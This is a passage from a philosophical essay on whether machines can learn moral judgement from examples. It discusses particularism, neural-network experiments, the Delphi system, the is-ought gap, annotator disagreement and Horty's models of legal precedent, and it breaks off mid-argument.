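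The nurse's promise to the frightened patient works similarly. Her promise favours sitting with him at four o'clock. Dancy pointed out in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a promise made under duress may not bind. The absence of duress is therefore an enabler, but it would be odd for the nurse to offer it as a reason for sitting with someone. If the patient tells her at three o'clock that his sister is coming and the nurse need not bother, he releases her from the promise, which cancels the reason. The bleeding patient's need only outweighs the reason, so she would still owe the frightened patient an apology, which she would not owe if he had released her.

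It can be hard to tell whether a reason has been cancelled or outweighed. Guarini (2013), in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, suggests comparing cases. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people behind him will die unless he moves. They can escape only by killing him in one version, by gravely wounding him in another, and by asking him to exert himself a little in a third. Someone might think all three acts are permissible, but the killing still resembles the wounding much more than it resembles the request. According to Guarini, this is because killing still counts against the act, even though saving everyone outweighs it. If the rescue had cancelled this reason, the killing should have looked as innocent as the request.

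Atomists, who oppose holism, hold that a genuine reason always counts the same way. They can say that holists mistake part of a reason for the whole. The whole reason to return a borrowed item is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and this always favours returning it. But a reason that includes every relevant condition will rarely recur, and few people have anything so elaborate in mind when they act.

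Even if holism is true, morality might still be codifiable, because principles can mention enablers and defeaters. Kant, for example, arguably held that the fact that an act would make someone happy favours it if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replied that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". But Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued that whether they are accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malice always stops a pleasure from being good.

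In 2007, Selim Berker raised a different problem for particularists, who hold both that reasons vary with context and that no finite formula determines the verdict from the reasons in a case. We normally understand a fact that "counts in favour" of an act as contributing to the verdict. Berker argued that without some regular way of combining these contributions, the phrase is an empty metaphor.

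### A feature that changes sign

A small example shows how holism and a formula can go together. Suppose an audience's enjoyment normally makes an event better, but makes it worse if the event is cruel, such as the public humiliation of a shy man. Let pleasure be 1 if the audience enjoys the event and 0 if not, and let cruelty be 1 or 0 in the same way. A simple additive model gives each feature a fixed weight:

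value = a + b × pleasure + c × cruelty

In this model, enjoyment changes the value by b in every context. But b would have to be positive for ordinary events and negative for cruel ones, so no choice of b is right. Multiplying the two features solves the problem:

value = pleasure − 2 × pleasure × cruelty

Enjoyment now adds 1 when there is no cruelty and subtracts 1 when there is. The formula measures only what the enjoyment contributes, so a humiliation that nobody enjoys scores 0. A score for the whole event would also subtract something for the cruelty itself. The table compares the formula with the additive model that fits it best by squared error, assuming all four cases are equally common.

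| Pleasure | Cruelty | Value by the formula | Closest additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The additive model gives pleasure a weight of zero because enjoyment makes events better as often as it makes them worse. On average it seems irrelevant, just as distance from the hospital did in Bench-Capon's analysis. The model still gives the innocent pleasure a positive score and the cruel pleasure a negative one, so checking only whether it rated these two events good or bad would not reveal the mistake.

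A neural network can represent the formula with a single hidden unit, an intermediate quantity between the inputs and the output. Let h be pleasure + cruelty − 1, or 0 if that would be negative. Then h is 1 only when both features are present, and the output can be pleasure − 2h. Although every weight is fixed once training ends, pleasure can still raise the output in one case and lower it in another. It always adds 1 directly, but when cruelty is also present it subtracts 2 through h.

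The formula is also a principle, and a short one, so it bears out the point that holism is compatible with codification. An atomist could even accept it, since it is equivalent to

value = pleasure × (1 − cruelty) − pleasure × cruelty

This version has two features, innocent pleasure and cruel pleasure, with the first always counting in favour and the second always against. The two versions agree on every case, so the verdicts cannot show whether a system that fits those verdicts treats pleasure holistically or atomistically.

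Realistic cases have many more features. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and any one feature can appear alongside 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of the others. The hospital's 9,000 training reports would cover less than 1 per cent of the possible cases. If each combination could have either verdict regardless of the verdicts on similar combinations, a system could learn nothing about unseen cases from those reports. Any given unseen case would be permissible in exactly half of the possible ways to complete the table of verdicts.

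Learning becomes possible if interactions between features are limited. If 20 features interact only in pairs, a formula needs one constant, 20 weights for single features and 190 for pairs, or 211 numbers in all. Three-way interactions add another 1,140. A system could plausibly estimate either set from 9,000 sufficiently varied reports, and in both cases a feature could count for a judgement in one context and against it in another. Holism therefore rules out simple additive models but not learning from examples.

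Guarini makes a related argument against extreme holism, the view that no feature even tends to count for or against anything. If that were true, a learner would have to store every case separately and could not generalise, much like the lookup table for Dutch tort law. Dancy allowed that features can have a default direction, which context may reverse. Pain, for example, would be bad unless something explained why it was not.

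### Words without a common shape

The pleasure example assumed that someone had already marked each event as cruel or not, and marking them may be the hardest part. It is cruel to pull the wings off a fly, to read a shy boy's love letter aloud to his class, or to let an old man wait all day for a visit that nobody intends to make. A surgeon's incision does more physical damage than reading the letter aloud, but it isn't cruel.

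In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell suggested that the cases covered by a word like "cruel" may have nothing in common that we could identify without evaluating them, a claim philosophers call shapelessness. An outsider who couldn't see why people object to cruelty might memorise all their past uses of the word and still be unable to predict the next one. In *Naturalism and Normativity*, McNaughton and Rawling compare such cases to tin openers, which are all physical objects although physics has no category for them.

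Shapelessness would make short moral codes less useful than they look. "Never be cruel" is brief, but only someone who can already recognise cruelty can follow it. Some of these principles are true but trivial. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that even a particularist can accept that murder is always wrong if "murder" just means wrongful killing.

The weaker form of the claim is that the meaning of "cruel" includes no descriptive pattern. Someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover one, as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. The stronger form is that there is no pattern to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that generalists, who think morality depends on principles, want an argument for the stronger form, and that reflecting on the meanings of words doesn't seem to provide one.

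Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked it in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They began from the way descriptive facts guide our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we hear that this saved a life and think it right, until we learn that it also cost many more lives. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. We learn words like "wrong" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples, and can then apply them to new cases.
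2. Two cases cannot differ in whether they are wrong or cruel unless they also differ descriptively.
3. If the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, nothing in them could guide us to the new cases.
4. So there is a pattern, and in principle someone could state it.

Particularists face a dilemma. If the cases a moral word applies to share no pattern, it is a mystery how anyone learns the word. If they do share one, morality can be codified, which particularists deny.

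Some particularists reject the third step. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepted for the sake of argument that we learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that this requires similarities only a generalist could accept. The examples of cruelty may be alike in being cruel, and a child who comes to care about others' suffering learns to see this directly. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that the child has no sixth sense for cruelty, so her brain has to reach the judgement from the words she hears and the faces she sees. But it may also rely on her own reactions to each scene, in which case the pattern might be partly a fact about people like her, and an outsider looking only at the scenes could miss it.

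The existence of a pattern shows little by itself. Chappell (2008) observes that even a grid of sixteen dots contains indefinitely many patterns. One can see it as four squares, for instance, or group the dots in other ways. Two learners could find different patterns in the same examples and reach different conclusions about the next case, as the networks in Bench-Capon's experiment did with age.

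Others accept that there is a pattern but deny that stating it would produce a moral principle. We can all use the word "knowledge", yet philosophers have spent lifetimes trying and failing to define exactly when someone knows something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that such failures make it reasonable to doubt whether moral principles without exceptions exist. The evidence is only suggestive, since a pattern might be too complicated for philosophers to have found.

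A complete description of every possible wrong act would be a true generalisation, but enormously long and full of irrelevant detail. Both sides generally agree that a principle must explain why acts are wrong, which such a list would not do. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also examines the argument from step 2 and concludes that it gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

This last reply seems the strongest, but accepting it still means granting much of what someone building a learning system needs. The system needs a pattern it can learn from examples, whether or not a philosopher would accept that pattern as an explanation. Step 3 supports the existence of such a pattern only to the extent that people actually agree on new cases.

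### Networks trained on moral cases

Neural networks appealed to particularists because a network learns from examples without anyone stating a principle. Its designers write rules for adjusting the weights, but these rules do not mention killing or promises. When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong, Dancy suggested that networks might show how.

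Paul Churchland had argued for years that moral knowledge is more like a trained network than a set of sentences. In a network, the values of the hidden units place each case at a point in an abstract space, and training arranges the points so that cases needing the same response lie close together. On Churchland's view, someone with moral experience recognises a new situation by its closeness to familiar types. His paper *Rules* adds that it is surprisingly hard to write rules that would make someone a skilled pianist or chess player, and that if moral knowledge consisted of countless rules, no living creature could find and apply the relevant ones in time.

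Andy Clark agreed with Churchland that much moral skill works without rules, but thought Churchland had neglected language. In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), he argued that stated principles help people with different experiences point out features of a case to one another and work out a solution together. A principle can help in this way even if nobody makes judgements by applying it.

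Guarini tested some of these ideas on a very small network, with eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. In each case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, killed the other or allowed the other to die. There were six possible motives, including revenge and self-defence, and eight possible consequences, including the suffering of innocent people and freedom from an imposed burden. The network received each case one phrase at a time, and 24 further units stored the previous values of the hidden units as a short-term memory. Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. It learned much better when it had to classify the incomplete case after each phrase than when it gave a verdict only at the end.

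He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. The training cases included four in which someone killed to escape an imposed burden, labelled impermissible, and four in which someone allowed a death for the same purpose, labelled permissible. The test set had 33 new cases of each type, and the network classified all 66 to match those labels. It also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although every killing in the training cases had come with a motive or consequence.

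Guarini thinks modest principles better explain these results, although the network appears to have learned without any. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden as a result, the network classified the act as "permissible". Escaping the burden therefore seems to count in favour of an act, and killing seems to count more heavily against it. Guarini uses the term "weak contributory standard" for a principle that specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much.

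The hidden units supported this interpretation. Guarini measured how far a case of killing to escape a burden lay from the permissible and the impermissible cases, using a statistical distance that accounts for the spread of each group. The case was closer to the permissible group, although the network classified it as impermissible. He suggests that the first layer of weights gave more influence to freedom from the burden, and the last layer to the prohibition on killing. The resemblance to permissible cases would be hard to explain if the network treated killing to escape a burden only as an indivisible whole.

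Guarini was interested in networks that represent cases as similar but classify them differently, because people sometimes notice similarities between cases they judge differently. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, imagined that someone kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a dying violinist. She compared unplugging yourself with abortion after rape, and the comparison has changed some readers' minds about abortion. Such a network is at least a simple model of how people could already represent a similarity that an argument like Thomson's then brings to their attention.

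Guarini acknowledges that other measures of distance might group the cases differently. He also gave the network descriptions that contained little except morally important features, so it never had to learn to distinguish relevant features, such as revenge, from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of a coat. A simple additive model could reproduce the network's verdicts on killing and burdens by giving killing a larger weight than freedom, without any feature counting for an act in one case and against it in another. Those verdicts therefore show little about whether a network can learn the kind of context-dependence that holists have in mind.

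The debate about networks and principles also depends on what counts as stating a pattern. A generalist can point out that a trained network is itself a finite formula, so if its verdicts were always right, a finite description of right and wrong would exist. But nobody could use a page of weights as a premise in an argument. Guarini therefore asks whether a standard is surveyable, meaning short enough to use in practical reasoning. He thinks mathematical analysis might one day show that features have strong general tendencies whose exceptions nobody could list in ordinary language, in which case generalists and particularists would each be partly right.

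### New kinds of case

Guarini's network could not handle a feature missing from its training. His example is someone who knows that rape and slavery are wrong but has no concept of autonomy. When she learns the concept, the two wrongs look alike to her, because both deny a person control of her own life. Retraining the network on redescribed versions of all the old cases would be slow, whereas people can change their view at once. Guarini thought several cooperating networks might do better, but he had not built them.

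In a related argument about people, the generalists McKeever and Ridge held that a wise person could be reliable across the full range of new cases only if there were finitely many considerations, with regular enablers and defeaters. Their critics reply that nobody needs to be that reliable, and that moral skill may cover many new cases but still fail in utterly unfamiliar circumstances.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to expect such failures to be a bigger problem in ethics than elsewhere. He starts with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies do not fit. If so, a language model could use the truths in its training data to fill gaps and correct errors. Given that Prague is east of Paris and Kyiv is east of Prague, it could work out that Kyiv is east of Paris, even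 if some web page was wrong about this. Queloz calls truths systematic when they are consistent and support one another in this way.

Queloz doubts that truths about values are like this, because he takes seriously the pluralism of Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Like Ross, they recognised several distinct values that can conflict, and they held that these often have no common unit of measurement. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but the nurse can find that loyalty to one patient conflicts with the safety of another without being mistaken about either value. She has to judge which matters more here, and the value she overrides still matters, so she feels regret. Queloz argues that, to the extent that values conflict in this way, a model has less to guide it when it moves beyond its data.

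A model can still represent a conflict between considerations. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a system that generates 100 considerations for a situation, filters them for relevance and estimates whether each supports or opposes the act. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it might list both honesty and the friend's well-being. Queloz thinks such lists can remind people of considerations they overlooked. But Kaleido learned from examples generated by GPT-4, so its relevance scores mainly reflect what GPT-4 is likely to mention, and they do not measure how important a consideration is to the person choosing.

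He adds that this person must decide for herself in any case, since even with advice about what to do, she still has to decide whether to follow it. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) considers what this implies for systems tailored to individual users. The point about deciding for oneself has less force against the hospital's program, which judges what other people did and doesn't make anyone's decisions for them.

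The claim that moral truths are inconsistent can be challenged. Loyalty can favour staying while safety favours leaving, and this is no more a contradiction than two ropes pulling a boat in different directions. Queloz's own formulation, that one ought to do something in light of one value and ought not to do it in light of another, seems consistent for the same reason. He needs to claim instead that knowing how such conflicts were resolved in some cases tells us little about the next one.

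Suppose the nurse makes her promise to a patient with dementia, who will have forgotten it by four o'clock. In the hospital's reports, every patient remembered, so breaking a promise always went with disappointing someone. A program trained on these reports could have learned to classify either as wrong, and nothing in the reports shows which it should be. Other moral judgements might help, though. If the staff also think it wrong to ignore the wishes of an unconscious patient who will never find out, that suggests one can wrong people without disappointing them. Moral judgements support one another to some degree, and a language model is trained on far more of them than the hospital's program.

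Queloz accepts that science may be a patchwork too, though he thinks its parts at least describe one material world, and he allows that models may find other ways to go beyond their data. He argues that the less systematic values are, the harder they should be to learn, but he doesn't measure how systematic they are. That probably varies from question to question. Most of the staff might agree about the unconscious patient but be divided about the one with dementia. If so, another 9,000 reports about patients who remembered would not settle the dementia case.

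## From what people judge to what is justified

The hospital could find out what its staff think about the dementia case by asking them. But even if it collected every employee's verdict on every imaginable broken promise, giving the program an excellent record of what they think, the staff might be wrong. If they all believed that promises to poor patients don't count, their verdicts would be just as consistent, and a program could fit them just as well.

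### Hume's gap

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Applied to fitted systems, his complaint becomes an argument:

1. The training data record what people judged.
2. No set of facts about what people judged entails, on its own, that any verdict is justified.
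3. More data of the same kind add only more facts about what people judged.
4. So no amount of such data entails that any verdict is justified.

John Searle (1964) thought a promise could cross Hume's gap from "is" to "ought". If Jones says to Smith, in ordinary circumstances, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars", then Jones has promised, so he has put himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics replied that the last steps assume that promises really bind people. An anthropologist could report that a community treats Jones as bound without agreeing that he is. Even if Searle was right, his argument starts from what Jones did, whereas the hospital's labels record what other people thought about what someone did, and the second premise concerns only facts about what people thought.

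A relativist could still reject that premise by holding that an act is justified in a community whenever most members judge that it is. But the labels do not support this theory of justification over its rivals. The theory also implies that anyone who disagrees with most of their community about whether an act is justified must be wrong.

The second premise therefore looks secure, but entailment is a very demanding standard. Past sunrises don't entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they are good evidence that it will, and we can learn from evidence of this kind. Moving from step 4 to the claim that a fitted system cannot learn what is justified requires assuming that a system can learn only what its data entail, which is false. It matters more whether people's verdicts are evidence of what is justified, and whether collecting more of them improves that evidence.

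### A vote among 101 judges

Suppose 101 people judge an incident independently, and each has a probability p of giving the right verdict. The probability that the majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, although each judge is only slightly better than a coin. The Marquis de Condorcet published a result of this kind in 1785, and people often cite it in favour of democracy. But if p is 0.4, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. With 1,001 judges, its chance of being right falls below one in a billion.

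We cannot tell from the votes alone whether the judges are more often right or wrong. Suppose 61 of the 101 judges call the incident permissible. If it is permissible and each judge is right with probability 0.6, the chance of this split is C(101, 61) × 0.6⁶¹ × 0.4⁴⁰. If it is not permissible and each judge is right with probability 0.4, each has a 0.6 chance of saying "permissible", so the split has the same probability. A larger sample makes the majority more likely to be right if each judge is better than chance, and more likely to be wrong if each is worse.

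The calculation also assumes that the judges decide independently. If all 101 trained under the same ward sister and repeat her opinion, the majority is right as often as she is, and their 101 labels give no more information than one.

With factual questions, we can often check how reliable people are. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close, which anyone could confirm by weighing the ox. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because it has no single answer that we can verify empirically.

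Despite that objection, moral verdicts still have some value as evidence. We would distrust a group of judges who saw nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun, and we would trust them a little more if they got a range of such easy cases right. But this check relies on our own moral judgement about the easy cases, which the labels did not supply. Without any such check, purely empirical systems have to "get lucky with ethical inputs", as Olson puts it in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*.

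### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn moral judgement from a large body of verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released to the public in October 2021. The first paper on it, *Delphi* (2021), gave an example of the difficulty: helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a fuller account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

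On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, then one of the leading general-purpose models. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, its accuracy was 86.9 per cent, and with all of them it was 93.2 per cent. A thousand times as much data therefore raised agreement with the same sort of crowd by about six percentage points.

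Members of the public soon got strange answers from Delphi. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it called spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful but said $15 million was okay. Visitors also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", made by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. They counted any disagreement with a statement as an error. The error rate was 1.3 per cent overall, but about 6 per cent for statements describing people by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The original wording can be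 read as a description of how the world is, and in many places poor people cannot exercise these rights in practice. Some of Delphi's errors may therefore come from confusing the two kinds of statement that Hume distinguished, those about what is and those about what ought to be.

The standard for this test came from the declaration rather than from the crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers shared a prejudice, Delphi would have had to reproduce it to score perfectly on their unseen judgements. The researchers later chose 78,131 questions that visitors had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Retraining Delphi on the corrected answers reduced the error rate from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. As with the pensioners' benefit, data helped most when someone had an idea of where the mistakes were.

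Talat and colleagues object to the whole project. They argue that because moral judgements concern how things ought to be, a system that outputs them is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. Since Delphi learned from what people think, it implicitly treats the average opinion as correct. They point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against the Roma, which a system trained on local opinion could inherit. They also object that the data mix morality with other things. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk when you are allergic to soy is "bad", though doing so is unwise but hardly immoral.

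Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgements, which the researchers do not necessarily endorse. They say it is "certainly not ready" to guide anyone's daily decisions. They add that learning from many people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing down principles would. They defend their broad choice of data by citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. This might justify including table manners, but it does not justify including soy milk, which is bad for the drinker and breaks no convention.

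Their main reply is right about prediction itself. A pollster who forecasts that 60 per cent of voters will call a policy unjust has not called it unjust herself, and Delphi's answers could have been worded the same way, as "most of these crowdworkers would say it's wrong". But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers have used it to steer game-playing programs away from harmful acts. In those uses Delphi's predictions serve as a moral standard, which somebody has to defend.

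### Describing a fact and judging a breach

The argument from Hume's gap applies even when the data record people's judgements about the question at issue, but often they record answers to a different question. For example, someone enforcing a rule against large dogs might ask people which dogs are large, train a system on the answers, and treat every large dog as a breach. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same results as asking people directly whether a dog breaks the rule.

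The researchers invented four codes, each with three prohibited features, any one of which counted as a violation. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts. In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers used their answers to determine whether the item violated it. In the normative condition, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, which gave 40,000 labels per condition for each code. The 3,373 participants were crowdworkers in the United States and Canada.

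| Code | Prohibited features | Extra violations in the descriptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | much bare skin; text or images; short shorts or skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in flats | large; badly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscenity | under 8 points |

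The last column gives the average difference between the two groups in the percentage of people whose answers implied a violation. That percentage was higher among people who only described the items in all four cases. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among meals whose descriptions were contentious, with at least 20 per cent of people dissenting, the figure was 63 per cent.

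Part of the difference could come from the way the researchers combined the answers. If someone has an independent 20 per cent chance of saying yes to each of three unclear features, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

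Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that people who knew the rule were imagining an office or a school, and so understood "high skin exposure" differently. In a third condition, the researchers mentioned the setting but not the rule, and the answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

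They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake might harm someone. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. If a wrong accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation, it is best to report a violation only when its probability is above c/(c + 1). This threshold is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 0.67 when a wrong accusation is twice as bad. In the second case, someone who is 60 per cent sure that a dog is large would call it large if asked to describe it, but would not report its owner.

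Systems trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. Those trained on descriptions predicted people's direct judgements less accurately and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For the comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by about 2 per cent, while training the smaller model on direct judgements instead of descriptions raised it by 5.5 per cent. Results for the comments varied widely between runs.

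The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the codes were fictional, the participants came from one crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers chose items that arguably had at least one prohibited feature. The hospital should still take the result seriously. If it asks staff whether a promise was broken and whether a colleague was nearby, then calculates the verdict by formula, its program will probably be harsher than if it asks them whether the nurse did wrong.

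Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as the correct target because the aim is to automate the judgements people actually reach. This suits that aim, but the lenient verdicts record only what people said. A school might have good reason to want its meal policy applied more strictly than the participants applied it.

### When reasonable people disagree

Suppose 20 staff members judge each incident at the hospital, and 12 call a particular incident permissible. If the engineers keep only the majority verdict, the training data omits the eight dissenting judgements. If they train the program on all 20 labels, the average loss for this incident is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), where q is the program's probability for "permissible". This loss is lowest when q is 0.6, so the program at least learns how divided the staff are.

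But it does not learn why. All 20 people may have hesitated because the report was vague, in which case a few more details could lead them to agree. Or 12 may be sure that safety comes first and eight equally sure that the nurse betrayed her patient, in which case more details might not change anyone's mind. To tell these cases apart, the engineers need to know who gave each label. If the same eight people dissent whenever loyalty conflicts with safety, they probably value loyalty more than their colleagues do.

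Averaging can also produce a verdict that the averaged reasons don't support. For example, three managers might agree that the nurse is to blame if and only if her promise was binding and someone else could have helped the bleeding patient.

| | Promise was binding | Someone else could have helped | Nurse is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Manager 2 | yes | no | no |
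| Manager 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority view is not, because most managers accept each condition for blame and yet most find the nurse blameless. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved that no voting method can avoid it while meeting a few modest requirements. A program trained on the bottom row would fit a rationale that no manager holds.

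Dissent also has value over time. Talat and colleagues observe that the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people both began with disagreement. They call a moral system derived from existing opinion "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but nobody can argue with it. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, their earlier response to Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) noted that Delphi's makers had repeatedly described their data as diverse but had given no evidence that the crowdworkers held diverse moral views. They added that conflicting views would be welcome in a survey but awkward for a system that gives a single verdict on each case.

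Keeping every annotator's labels avoids that awkwardness only until someone has to act, since the hospital must either discipline the nurse or not. One option, which Gordon and colleagues (2022) call jury learning, is to predict how each annotator would judge a new case and let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. The hospital could then say openly that, for example, half the votes should come from patients. It would still have to justify that choice and decide which dissent is reasonable. Somebody who values loyalty highly deserves a vote, but somebody who thinks promises to the poor don't count may not, and the hospital can't settle that from the labels alone.

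### Where moral learning starts

Children also learn about promises from other people's verdicts. They hear "but you promised" long before anyone offers them a theory of obligation, and their parents did not derive the duty to keep promises from neutral facts. If starting from what others judge made it impossible to learn what is justified, hardly anyone would know that cruelty is wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that a system cannot learn what is justified because its data come from people's judgements. But it does not show that verdicts alone would be enough, because a child also minds when someone breaks a promise to her, can ask why, and can tell her parents that they are being unfair. Olson thinks learners do have to rely on others for social norms, which keep changing, but should grasp some basic moral norms without evidence of what others judge.

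The records available to language models contain arguments as well as verdicts. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out to an audience in New York State that Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a black person committed them, but only two if a white person did. He argued that Virginia was thereby admitting that a slave is a responsible being. He was using a premise of the slaveholders' own laws to argue against their verdict. A system fitted only to the verdicts of white Virginians would have learned that slavery was permissible. A system also trained on Douglass's speech, and able to recognize that his argument was sound, would have had grounds to disagree with the majority.

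Defenders of slavery also published arguments, and a system trained to predict text is rewarded equally for accurately continuing good and bad arguments. Being somewhat able to tell them apart may help it predict, since people sometimes concede when an objection is good, but the data don't guarantee that it will learn to.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the most developed account of how justification can begin with existing judgements, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a partial implementation of it. In 1951 Rawls proposed collecting people's judgements about particular cases and looking for principles that would account for them. He wanted only considered judgements by competent judges, meaning roughly that the judges were informed and calm and had nothing to gain. Delphi's crowdworkers did not have to meet these conditions. By 1971 Rawls thought that one must sometimes revise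 a principle because it conflicts with a firm judgement about a case, and sometimes give up the judgement because the principle is more convincing. He called the result of this process reflective equilibrium.

Someone who reasons like this does not have to cross Hume's gap, because they start with a normative premise. A nurse convinced that promises to poor patients count starts from the premise that they count, not from the fact that she believes they do. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making convictions consistent does not make them credible, and a thorough bigot could be consistent. Rawls's defenders can answer that no other starting point is available, and that the method has sometimes exposed prejudice, as when Douglass showed slaveholders that their own laws conflicted with their view of slaves.

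It is less clear that a fitted program has convictions to start from, but Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that imitates part of the method. It splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the judgement that leaves the fewest serious conflicts among these verdicts. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on extreme questions from the public, such as whether genocide is acceptable for the greater good, and fell by 2 per cent on the Norm Bank. The program can override a rule in a particular case, but it has no way to identify a rule as badly formulated.

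## What a recorded reason adds to a recorded verdict

Apart from Gert's ten rules, the extended version of Delphi had only verdicts to work from. In common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, a judge usually also explains why one side won, and later judges have to respect the decision in similar cases. The philosopher John Horty has worked out mathematically what a past decision requires of later courts with and without the stated reason, and the difference between the two results is what the reason adds to the verdict.

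### A stolen trade secret

Horty's models describe a case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, illustrate them with disputes over trade secrets. Suppose a plaintiff sues a rival firm for misusing its secret and wins. Four factors were present:

- p1, for the plaintiff: the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff;
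- p2, for the plaintiff: the plaintiff had taken measures to protect the secret;
- d1, for the defendant: the information was available elsewhere;
- d2, for the defendant: the plaintiff had told outsiders.

A new case has only p1 and d1. The defendant deceived the plaintiff and the information was available elsewhere, but this plaintiff took no security measures and told no outsiders. Does the earlier decision oblige the court to find for the plaintiff?

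In what Horty called the result model, the earlier verdict shows only that all the winner's factors together outweighed all the loser's, or {d1, d2} < {p1, p2}. The plaintiff must also win any case in which its own side is at least as strong and the defendant's side is no stronger. But the verdict doesn't establish how strong p1 is without p2, because the security measures may have decided the case. Finding for the defendant in the new case would imply {p1} < {d1}, which is compatible with the earlier verdict, so the court is free to decide either way.

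Now suppose the first judge wrote that the plaintiff won because the defendant had deceived it. Horty's reason model uses this statement as follows:

1. The judge treated p1 as enough for the plaintiff to win despite d1 and d2, so {d1, d2} < {p1}.
2. Removing a factor from the defendant's side cannot strengthen it, so {d1} < {p1}.
3. In the new case, the only possible reason for finding for the defendant is d1, and this would imply {p1} < {d1}.
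4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the plaintiff must win.

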